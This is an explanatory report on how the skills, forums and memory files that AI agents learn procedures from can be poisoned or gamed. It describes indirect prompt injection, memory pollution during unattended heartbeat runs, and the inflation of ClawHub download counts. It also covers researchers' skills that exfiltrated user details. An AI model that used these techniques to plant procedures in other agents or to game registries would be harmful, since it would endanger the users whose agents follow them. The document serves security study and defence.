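# Manipulation of the online content that AI agents learn procedures from

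## What do AI agents learn from online, and how is it ranked?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete tasks, for example by browsing the web, running code or installing software. It works in a loop. The model receives its context, a text containing its instructions and the conversation so far, and responds with a request to use a tool. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next round. The model has general knowledge from its training but often lacks the specific procedure a task requires, and it can look for one online.

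Agents learn some procedures from user-generated content, which is content on pages the public can write to, such as forum threads and wikis. Other procedures come as skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. Its main file is usually named SKILL.md. People and agents look for skills in registries, which are public catalogues such as ClawHub and skills.sh. Forums and registries rank their content partly by engagement signals, which are counts or scores that users or agents produce, such as upvotes, stars, ratings and downloads.

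A manipulator can therefore target the content or the counts. Poisoning means planting false or harmful material in a source so that a system that reads or learns from it behaves as the attacker wants. One technique is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in outside content and the agent treats it as an instruction, although its user never gave it. Poisoning can also work without an instruction. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that contains no command but recommends one version of a program for an upcoming installation. An agent that has read the email may choose that version several days later.

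### Learning stored as text

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. Reading a forum thread leaves the weights unchanged, and the agent keeps anything it learns from the thread as text.

Zhang and colleagues describe two layers of memory in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in early 2026. Short-term memory is the context of the current session: the conversation, the output of tools, and the pages the agent has opened. When the context grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Long-term memory is stored in ordinary files, mainly MEMORY.md, which holds lasting knowledge, and a set of daily notes. The agent can write to these files when its owner tells it to or unasked. The software loads MEMORY.md into the context at the start of the next session, so a sentence saved in one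 session can affect what the agent does in a later one. Skills also work through the context. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, note that an agent can reuse a skill's instructions without fine-tuning, which is further training of the model.

A "learned procedure" is a way of doing a task that an agent has stored as text, in a skill or a memory, and reuses later. An owner who suspects a learned procedure can open the file and correct or delete it, which is much harder with something in the model's weights. But a false procedure in a file takes effect at once, and its author doesn't have to get it past the developer who trains the model. Public pages can also reach the weights if a developer trains a later model on them. A false procedure learned that way would affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a false line in one MEMORY.md affects one agent.

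### From a published page to an action

Suppose someone writes a short procedure for renaming the photographs in a folder: copy the folder, rename each photograph so that its name begins with the date, then count the files to check that none is missing.

First the author publishes it as a forum post or a skill, which takes little effort. In early February 2026, ClawHub required only that publishers have a week-old account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). A manipulator who writes the procedure controls every word and could, for example, leave out the copying.

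A platform then ranks the content. On a forum the ranking depends largely on votes, while in a registry it also depends on the search function. Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's search score as a sum of three parts: how well the words of the query match the skill, how close the two are in meaning as measured by a language model, and 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). Because of the logarithm, each early download adds more to the score than a later one. Going from zero downloads to 579, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, raises the score by as much as going from 579 to about 336,000. A manipulator could add votes or downloads from accounts they control, or reword the skill so that it matches more searches.

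An agent may then find the post through a search, for example after its owner asks for help with photographs. It may also come across the post when nobody has asked for anything. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a scheduled run in which the agent checks mail, news feeds or forums without a message from its owner. In the late January 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues examined, these runs shared a session with the owner's conversation, and by default the owner saw nothing of them unless the agent raised an alert. The manipulator does not control the agent at this point but can make the post look credible with approving comments, a high score or an author's name that looks established.

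In the fourth step, storage, the agent writes a line about dates and photographs into its memory, or an experience-to-skill pipeline (software that turns records of past work or documents into new skills) makes the advice into a skill. The manipulator cannot reach the agent's files and can influence this step only by phrasing the post so that it looks worth keeping. The saved line may well lack provenance, a record of where it came from. Zhang and colleagues call this loss "source laundering", because a stranger's advice later appears as the agent's own knowledge.

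Some weeks later, the owner asks the agent to tidy a holiday folder, and the agent follows the procedure it stored. If the author left out the step of copying the files, there is no backup if the agent makes a mistake while renaming them. The manipulator doesn't have to do anything more. But if the procedure sends the agent to an outside page for details, the author can still change those details after the agent has stored the procedure.

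### How an agent loads a skill

An agent loads a skill into its context in stages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the skill format as an open standard in December 2025, and its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the usual sequence. When a session starts, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. If the agent judges that a skill is relevant to the current request, it opens the full SKILL.md. That file may refer to others, which the agent opens only if it needs them. For example, Anthropic's skill for PDF documents keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file. It also includes a script that extracts form fields, which the agent can run without reading the script into the context.

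For the renaming skill, this means that when the owner says "tidy my holiday pictures", the agent decides whether to use the skill from one line, perhaps "Renames photographs so that they sort by date". The rest of the file plays no part in that choice. This follows from Anthropic's description of the mechanism. *@skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such lines at 50 to 280 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill, which the model has to process with every message whether or not the skill is relevant. It also estimates, by argument rather than measurement, that an agent can reliably pick the right skill from fewer than a hundred installed ones. That limit supports the paper's case for its own protocol, which fetches skills by address without installing them. When an agent misses the right skill, the user gets no sign of it. Skill authors have reacted by padding their descriptions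 with conditions for when the agent must use the skill; in one from the payments company Stripe, these run to roughly 150 words.

A registry's ranking affects whether anyone finds and installs a skill, and the skill's description affects whether the agent then opens it. Downloads and stars help raise the ranking, and the wording of SKILL.md can both raise the ranking and make the agent more likely to open the skill.

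### How large the registries are

ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, has the best-documented history. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the number of listed skills nearly doubled in 91 days between March and June 2026, and that 63% of the listings visible in June dated from March and April alone. Growth then slowed. They partly reconstructed the March figure because a later crawl had overwritten most of the original records. ClawHub records each listing's downloads, stars, comments and versions, among other things.

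The front page of skills.sh, Vercel's *Agent Skills Directory*, ranks skills by number of installs. Other tabs show skills that are "Trending" over 24 hours or "Hot". In September 2026, Vercel's own find-skills ranked first, with 3.5 million installs.

| Registry or collection | Date (2026) | Number of skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 22 June | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
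| ClawHub | 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| SkillsDirectory | May | about 36,000 | Saha and colleagues |
| skills.sh | May | about 91,000 | Saha and colleagues |
| LobeHub | May | about 288,000 | Saha and colleagues |
| 1,133 public GitHub repositories | July | 56,804 | Yin and colleagues |
| skills.sh, counter on the leaderboard | September | 1,522,971 | Vercel |

These figures were counted in different ways, and adding them up would probably count many skills several times. The last row is the hardest to interpret. Its counter is very unlikely to show installs, since the top skill alone had more than twice that number. If it shows skills, either skills.sh grew almost seventeenfold between May and September or it counts skills differently from Saha and colleagues. Even the lowest figures are far more than an owner could check by hand.

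### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit whose members are AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Agents use an API, an interface for programs, to post in topical communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. Each agent also has karma, which *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes as a cumulative reputation score. Agents can sort a feed by "Hot", "New" or "Top", and a submolt's owners and moderators can pin posts. Votes therefore affect what other agents see, although *Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that they do not reflect the quality of a post.

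Moltbook is a large forum, though smaller than its membership figures suggest. It had 2,364,747 posts, 14,283,289 comments and 20,479 submolts as of 29 March, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). An October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Moltbook claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents when it was sold.

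Agents don't write everything on Moltbook unaided. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that nothing restricts humans from taking part, although the site presents them as observers. TechRadar reports that a misconfigured database let anyone post as any agent in the site's first days.

Several studies have treated Moltbook as a place where agents teach one another. In *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) watched it and similar forums daily for a month and saw agents pass on skills, workflows and ways of organising memory. Many agents described nearly the same set-up, with a long-term memory file, daily logs, notes on tools, and skill files. They acknowledge that shared default settings may partly explain the similarity. The researchers also ran their own agents on these forums, so they were studying communities they took part in.

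*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by most of the same team, sorted 231,080 posts by keyword after removing spam. It labelled posts as procedural if they contained words such as "built", "how", "tutorial" or "workflow".

| Period (2026) | Procedural share of posts | Mean comments, procedural posts | Mean comments, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
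| 27 January to 6 February | 14.8% | 47.5 | 31.7 |
| 7 to 9 February | 18.1% | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| 10 to 16 February | 18.3% | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Procedural posts kept their share as the audience for all posts dwindled. They drew far more comments than other posts only in the first period, and in the two later periods posts about consciousness and identity drew slightly more. Agents also had little discussion in which they might have corrected a faulty procedure, since 93% of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment. That share may be inflated for the busiest threads, because the sample included only the first hundred comments on each post.

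The share of Moltbook posts that count as teaching depends heavily on the keywords used to identify them. In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) searched only titles, using a narrower list of keywords, and found 1,755 procedural posts among 28,683, or 6%. These averaged 181.2 comments and 15.6 upvotes, compared with 51.4 comments and 6.4 upvotes for posts that were neither procedural nor conceptual. A single tutorial, on turning an email newsletter into a podcast, had about 74,000 comments, nearly a quarter of all those on procedural posts. Without it, the procedural average would fall to about 139 comments, still well above 51.4. A test based on ranks, which one extreme post cannot sway, also found a significant difference. On a forum that sorts by score, the extra upvotes would have put procedural posts in front of more agents.

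Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched more broadly still, for any language that prompts action. They found it in 18.4% of 39,026 posts, but their word list included words as common as "use" and "should", so the figure includes a lot of ordinary advice. Replies to these posts warned against risk more often than replies to other posts did.

None of these studies shows that an agent learned anything from what it read. An agent would store a procedure in files on its owner's private machine, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that these files are not accessible from Moltbook. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. The nearest thing to evidence is in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, where two coders read 138 comments and classed 12% as applying what the post taught, such as "Saving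 this to my local learnings". A language model can write that without saving anything, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents understood or acquired a skill.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for evidence of learning in agents' later posts. They split each agent's posts into successive blocks, for example of ten, and tested whether the next block moved closer to the posts that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly. It did not move that way any more than when they shuffled the scores at random. Agents' later posts also did not become more similar to a post they had commented on. These results are evidence against the idea that Moltbook changes how its members write. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents learn procedures, because an agent could save instructions for renaming photographs and follow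 them every week without ever posting about it.

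## Are votes and download counts good evidence, and do agents follow them?

Votes are useful evidence about a procedure if the voters judged or tried it and did not simply copy one another, though either condition can fail without anyone cheating. If both hold, an agent choosing between three ways of renaming photographs could sensibly pick the one with the highest score.

### Votes on Moltbook

The median post on Moltbook has no upvotes. *Form Without Function* counted the votes on 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from the forum's first 40 days, and found a mean of 2.40 upvotes per post and a maximum of 7,858. Agents rarely downvoted. Posts received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of the votes, whereas they typically make up 10 to 20% on Reddit. Votes on comments were even rarer. 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and all 6.7 million together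 received 1,084 downvotes. If one comment warned that the renaming procedure makes no backup and another praised the procedure, both would most likely have a score of zero.

The paper traces this to the agents' instructions. On each heartbeat, an agent with the Moltbook skill fetches a checklist from the site and works through it. That routine included commenting but never made upvoting an explicit step, although the site's guidance encouraged agents to upvote good posts. If this explanation is right, the lack of a vote does not indicate disapproval.

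The paper concludes that votes do not reflect quality, mainly because upvotes had almost no correlation with a post's length (r = 0.063, on a scale from −1 to 1) or with whether the post contained a link (r = 0.018). Only the number of comments had a sizeable correlation with upvotes (r = 0.317). The paper's explanation is that upvoted posts rise in the feed, where more agents see them, comment and vote.

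This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Length and links are poor measures of quality, since a correct procedure can be short, and the study did not rate the posts' quality directly. A few posts with thousands of votes can also distort the correlation. Longer posts were more likely to get a response, with 16.6% of posts of at most ten words receiving a comment or an upvote, compared with 84.8% of posts of 500 words or more. The finding that votes are scarce is better supported, and it means that scores cannot distinguish good posts from bad ones among the 53.9% with zero upvotes.

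De Marzo and colleagues compared upvotes and comments on Moltbook over eight months. On average, a post's upvotes grew with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, the two grow roughly in proportion. The gap remained among authors with similar karma or similar follower counts, and downvotes did not explain it. Its cause is unknown, but it makes a busy thread a weaker sign of approval on Moltbook than on Reddit.

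There may also be fewer independent voters than accounts. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Agents with the same owner may well share a model and instructions, and would then tend to vote alike even if the owner never asked them to.

### Karma as a sign of trust

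*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* views these scores much more favourably. It found a correlation of 0.43 between a poster's karma and number of followers in a sample of 3,050 posts. It says this confirms that karma is a "robust indicator" of trust, and that agents prefer to follow others who have proved reliable.

The correlation between karma and follower counts does not show that karma tracks reliability. An author whose post reached the top of the feed would gain both votes and followers from the exposure, even if the post's advice was wrong. The study would have needed a separate measure of reliability, such as how often the procedures of high-karma authors work, and it had none. A correlation of 0.43 also means that karma accounts for only about 18% of the variation in follower counts (0.43 squared).

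The correlation may not hold across the site. *Form Without Function*, which collected more than 108,000 agent profiles, found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers. Neither paper explains the difference. The smaller study aimed for 10,000 posts but ran into the site's limits on data collection, and because it sampled from posts, it probably included too many prolific authors. A few extreme accounts could also have a large effect on the correlation. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts, while the median agent had one point. *Form Without Function* infers that such accounts did not earn their karma through ordinary participation.

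### Downloads and stars

A download count records how many times people or programs fetched a skill, normally before trying it. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills on ClawHub had 46.93% of all downloads. Stars and comments are closer to a judgement of quality, but 77.86% of the listings had neither. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85.06% showed signs of sensitive capabilities such as running code or using the network, though the test was broad and a web address could be enough to trigger it.

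Xiong and Zhang also tested whether a skill's downloads in June predicted that it would still be listed in July. Overall, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain listed, but among skills created before late March, those with more downloads were less likely to remain. Remaining listed is only a rough sign of quality.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, examined whether popular skills are safer. They built an auditing system in which language models look for malicious patterns in a skill, compare its documentation with its code, and check whether it could be dangerous when combined with other skills. They ran it on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It approved 9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor findings, and marked 30.4% "conditional", meaning that someone should review them by hand. When they divided the skills into 25 groups by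 download rank, the conditional share stayed between about 20% and 35% in every group and did not fall as popularity rose.

The paper also states that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but it counts every skill with even a minor finding as a failure, even though the system approved most of them.

The lack of a trend across download ranks is also limited evidence. All 2,500 skills were in roughly the top 8% of the registry by downloads, so the audit provides no evidence on whether popular skills are safer than rarely downloaded ones. One model, Nex-N1, did the whole scan, and any random errors it made would partly hide a real trend. Results also vary widely between models. In a trial on the 20 most downloaded skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 45% as conditional, Nex-N1 10% and GPT-5.2-Codex 5%. Nex-N1's rate was well below its rate in the large scan, which hints that the most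 downloaded skills may be safer, though 20 skills are a small sample.

Stars on GitHub are similarly weak evidence. *SkillsVote* (2026) collected more than 1.68 million skills and removed those that were invalid, duplicated or of low quality. The remaining skills were only slightly more likely to come from repositories with many stars, which suggests that stars don't track quality closely. *Skill Constellations* (2026) found stars nearly useless for predicting which repositories others copy skills from. A repository's record of being copied identified four times as many later copies as its stars did. But being copied is also a form of popularity, and bad skills can be copied as well as good ones.

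Even an honest count of satisfied users could mislead an agent whose set-up differs from theirs. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same skills to three models, each running in three agent programs, and used software to check whether the agents completed each of 87 tasks. On 32 of the tasks (36.78%), the skills helped some of the nine combinations of model and program and made others worse. Sometimes an agent struggled to carry out the recommended procedure and would have done better without it. Cheng and colleagues considered only skills with at least 100 downloads, but did not test whether skills with more downloads work better.

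### The original Music Lab experiment

Unreliable votes and download counts do less damage if agents ignore them. Herding means choosing what others have chosen instead of relying on one's own assessment. It can start a cascade, in which each choice raises a count, the higher count attracts more choices, and an early lead grows regardless of the option's quality.

The best-known experiment is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands, and each person entered one of nine separate "worlds". In the independent world, people saw no download counts. In the eight social worlds, they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so any difference between social worlds came from the choices made inside them.

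The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the songs appeared in a random grid, and in the other, the social worlds listed them in order of downloads. In both, showing download counts made success more unequal, with popular songs becoming more popular. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were larger when songs were listed by popularity.

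The crowd's influence had limits. Later work by Salganik and Watts found that songs with strong appeal could eventually recover, and a 2022 reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that popularity came closer to the independent world's preferences as choices accumulated. But small pushes can still matter, as Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found in a randomised experiment published in 2013, where a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

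### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports a version of Music Lab for language models. The team, from Cornell and Stanford, generated 48 new songs so that no model could have seen them in training, and presented only their titles and lyrics. Each agent was a model given an age, gender, country and two favourite genres as a persona. It had no tools and no memory of other agents.

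Each agent saw all 48 titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four songs and decided whether to recommend each one to others. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

For each model the researchers created 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, with titles in random order and no counts
- eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents, with counts visible and titles in random order
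- eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents, with counts visible and the most recommended titles at the top

Agents in the influence worlds saw the counts both when picking titles and when judging lyrics. Comparing the weak-influence worlds with the independent world shows the effect of the counts, and comparing strong with weak influence shows the added effect of sorting. The experiment used 168,480 agents across 13 models.

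Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B. Stronger models have since come out and may behave differently.

### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

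Both main measures use a song's market share, its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. The independent world shows what a model's agents prefer when they choose alone. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the shares in an influence world are from those preferences:

D = Σ p(i) × ln( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p(i) is song i's share in the influence world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all songs. D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical.

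If there were only two songs, and agents split their recommendations 50/50 when choosing alone but 90/10 when they could see the counts, then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the real calculation, the researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song with no recommendations in the independent world would otherwise make the formula divide by zero.

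Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ from one another. It is the absolute difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over all songs. If song A wins 90/10 in one world and song B wins 90/10 in another, each song's share differs by 0.8, so unpredictability is 0.8. If A had won 90/10 in both worlds, unpredictability would be zero, although the divergence of each world would still be 0.37. High divergence with low unpredictability means that the counts changed the result in the same way each time. When both are high, the winner depends heavily on who happened to choose first.

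### How strongly the models followed the counts

Visible counts moved all 13 models away from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Sorting the titles increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 65% on average. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. When titles were sorted, every reasoning model except GPT-5 nano diverged less than all the non-reasoning models.

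Outcomes also became clearly less predictable. Under strong influence, a song's share differed between two worlds by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.3 points between two random halves of the independent world. The average share for the 48 songs is about 2.1%. Sorting made outcomes less predictable for every model except Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers also checked how well the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted those of all later agents. The table compares this with how well the independent world predicted a song's success. All figures are correlations.

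| Population | Weak influence: independent world | Weak influence: first 30 agents | Strong influence: independent world | Strong influence: first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (mean of 5) | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models (mean of 8) | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
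| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents almost entirely determined which options succeeded. GPT-5 under weak influence was the only case in which a model's independent preferences predicted success better than those early choices did. This sensitivity to early choices matters more to a manipulator than the average amount of herding, because a few early votes are easy to produce.

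Part of this behaviour may be reasonable, because the task was to decide whether to recommend a song to others, and what others have liked is relevant to that. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in its written reasoning every time counts were visible. But the counts came from copies of the same model with different personas, so they added much less information than counts from the same number of independent listeners would have.

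More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other tasks. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Unpredictability, relative to each model's own independent world, also fell with capability (−0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak). The 13 models differ in many ways, so these correlations don't show that capability itself is the cause. They make it likely, however, that newer models herd less on a task this simple, and the researchers expect the same.

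### Comparison with people

The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, but the best reasoning models came much closer to human results. Under strong influence, GPT-5 nearly matched human divergence, and Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

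The reasoning models compare better with people on inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all songs have equal shares and approaches one when a single song takes everything. Under strong influence, it rose by 0.31 for people, by about 0.19 for reasoning models and by about 0.44 for the other models. However, the models' coefficients started higher because, even when choosing alone, their agents concentrated on fewer songs than people did.

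The human and agent numbers are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. People listened to songs and chose how many to sample, while agents read lyrics and always picked four. People also downloaded songs for themselves, while agents recommended them to others. The researchers therefore treat the human data as a rough benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed.

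List position also complicates the comparison. In the independent worlds, people favoured songs near the top of the list far more than most models did. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may therefore come from people not reading to the end of the list. If so, the experiment understates how much more the models herd than people do. But visible counts may also make models pay more attention to the top. Listing the least popular songs first would help settle this, but Hashemi and colleagues have not yet tried it.

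### Whether cascades correct themselves

A cascade that starts badly does limited harm if later choices correct it. To test whether they do, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the independent ranking.

People's rankings moved closer to the independent ranking from the first half to the second in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation with it rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. The models' correlations rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. More capable models differed less from the independent ranking at first but did not reliably move closer to it later.

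Some models, such as GPT-5, had little to correct because their worlds stayed close to their independent preferences throughout, so a small change is not a failure. The lack of correction is a weakness for models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose worlds ended up far from the model's own preferences. The worlds stopped after 720 agents, and a longer run might have shown some recovery.

Reading more of the options reduced herding without removing it. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in all 13 models. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random did not reduce herding.

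### Ratings, likes and feeds

Shopping experiments give firmer evidence on whether counts affect what agents choose, because researchers can set the counts at random. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more likely to buy products with higher ratings and more reviews. They were also more likely to buy a product labeled "Overall Pick" and less likely to buy one labeled "Sponsored".

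Moving a product from the bottom row to the top also multiplied the odds that an agent would choose it over a given rival, by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling agents to ignore position made no significant difference, and the effect remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. Position can therefore affect agents' choices in some tasks, even though it didn't affect most models with song titles.

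The agents used ratings imprecisely. When one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. These models are now old, and such behavior can change quickly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from listings in the bottom row to those in the top row.

*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied likes and reshares in a simulation of the Chinese social network Weibo with 558 agents, all running on the small model Qwen-8B. In the baseline condition, the odds that an agent would like or share a post were about 102 times as high for each one-unit increase in the post's earlier engagement, measured on a logarithmic scale. The association was weaker when the feed contained more posts, but in a full feed it became much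 stronger when the prompt described sharing as the normal response.

The figure of 102 overstates the effect of the counts themselves. Peng and colleagues let likes build up naturally instead of assigning them at random, so a post that appealed to Qwen-8B would have collected both early and later likes because of that appeal. This problem is especially serious because all the agents ran on the same model. The study does show that agents' response to popularity depends on the wording of the prompt and the length of the feed.

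*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) studied agents that produced both the posts and the votes. Twelve agents with different personas and opinions debated a question of platform policy over six rounds. Some saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. Over 448 trials with seven small open-weight models, the ranked feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in wording, raising similarity by 0.008 to 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading other agents' posts could have caused this even without the ranking, since no group saw an unranked feed.

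The same trials tested whether several sources persuade better than one. Each agent saw one post from an adversary in the feed per round, either always from the same account or from four accounts in turn. Four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one. On an opinion scale from −3 to 3, the difference was +0.057 for the four core models and −0.040 for three larger ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

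This null result suggests that extra accounts help mainly by getting a message seen more often. The experiment did not test the effect of visible agreement, such as a high vote count, because no agent saw two of the adversary's posts side by side or a count of how many accounts supported the claim.

### From songs to procedures

The independent ranking of songs in the Music Lab experiments reflects taste, so a model that departs from it has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense. A procedure for renaming photographs, however, can be wrong, and an agent can test it on a copy of the folder by checking that every file is kept and correctly named. Failed tests could then stop a cascade, whereas nothing in the song experiment would have stopped one.

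There is some evidence that this kind of checking helps. Hashemi and colleagues cite Hussain and Nielbo (2026), who compared 23 models and studied ways of making them resist wrong answers from their peers. Most of these methods also made models less willing to accept right answers. Reasoning made models better at both resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones when they could work out the answer themselves, but not on harder questions or ones that depended on recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues show that software can test skills automatically, at least for tasks where success is clearly defined.

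But an agent usually has to choose a procedure before it can test one. Much like an agent looking at 48 titles, it sees names, short descriptions and counts, and opens a few. A better procedure further down the list is never tested. Testing may also miss the fault that matters. If the renaming procedure leaves out the backup, it will still work on most folders, and each success could earn it another upvote.

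Models do not always use facts they could check. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of tools to choose from. The models chose tools described with a specific, verifiable claim no more often than tools described with empty praise. When the description also mentioned a numerical limit in prose, praise made the models more likely to choose tools that could not do the job.

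Agents may also fail to correct a bad choice through repeated use. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. A standard algorithm that tries both options and gradually favours the one that does better mostly chose the better peer. The language models usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. An agent that treated procedures this way would keep using the first one that seemed to work, and a popularity ranking would strongly influence which one that was.

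## How are rankings and ratings gamed?

There are four main ways to game a ranking of skills: faking the count, borrowing the reputation of an established project, building up a count with harmless content and then changing the content, and wording a skill so that search functions and agents favour it. Most documented cases are tests by security researchers, who kept their skills harmless, but one was a real campaign to steal passwords and keys.

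### Faking the count

In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" on ClawHub. It promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, but according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, it showed users a message announcing a harmless hack. O'Reilly told The Stack that the registry counted every download request, without limiting the number of requests or checking for repeats by the same person. A script that repeatedly requested the skill raised its count above 4,000 and put it at the top of the download chart.

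By O'Reilly's count, 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill within eight hours. They had found and installed it themselves, though their agents then carried out its instructions. That is about one real user for every 250 fake downloads, but the fake downloads took almost nothing to produce. O'Reilly had no comparable skill with an uninflated download count, so it is unclear how many of the 16 would have tried this one anyway.

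O'Reilly told 404 Media that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, started releasing fixes immediately. By March, ClawHub limited how many requests one user or internet address could make and counted repeat downloads of the same skill only once an hour.

The security company Silverfort found a way around both checks that month. ClawHub's server had a separate function that added to the download counter directly, according to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*. The developers had apparently meant only the server to use this function, but they had declared it public, so anyone could call it without logging in. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then used the function to request more than 20,000 downloads. Within minutes, the skill was first in its category.

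Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Each time, it sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. There may have been far fewer than 3,900 users, because the figure counts executions, and an agent that checks a calendar every morning would add six. Silverfort writes that users found and installed the skill, which their agents then ran. Its figures do not show whether any agents installed it on their own.

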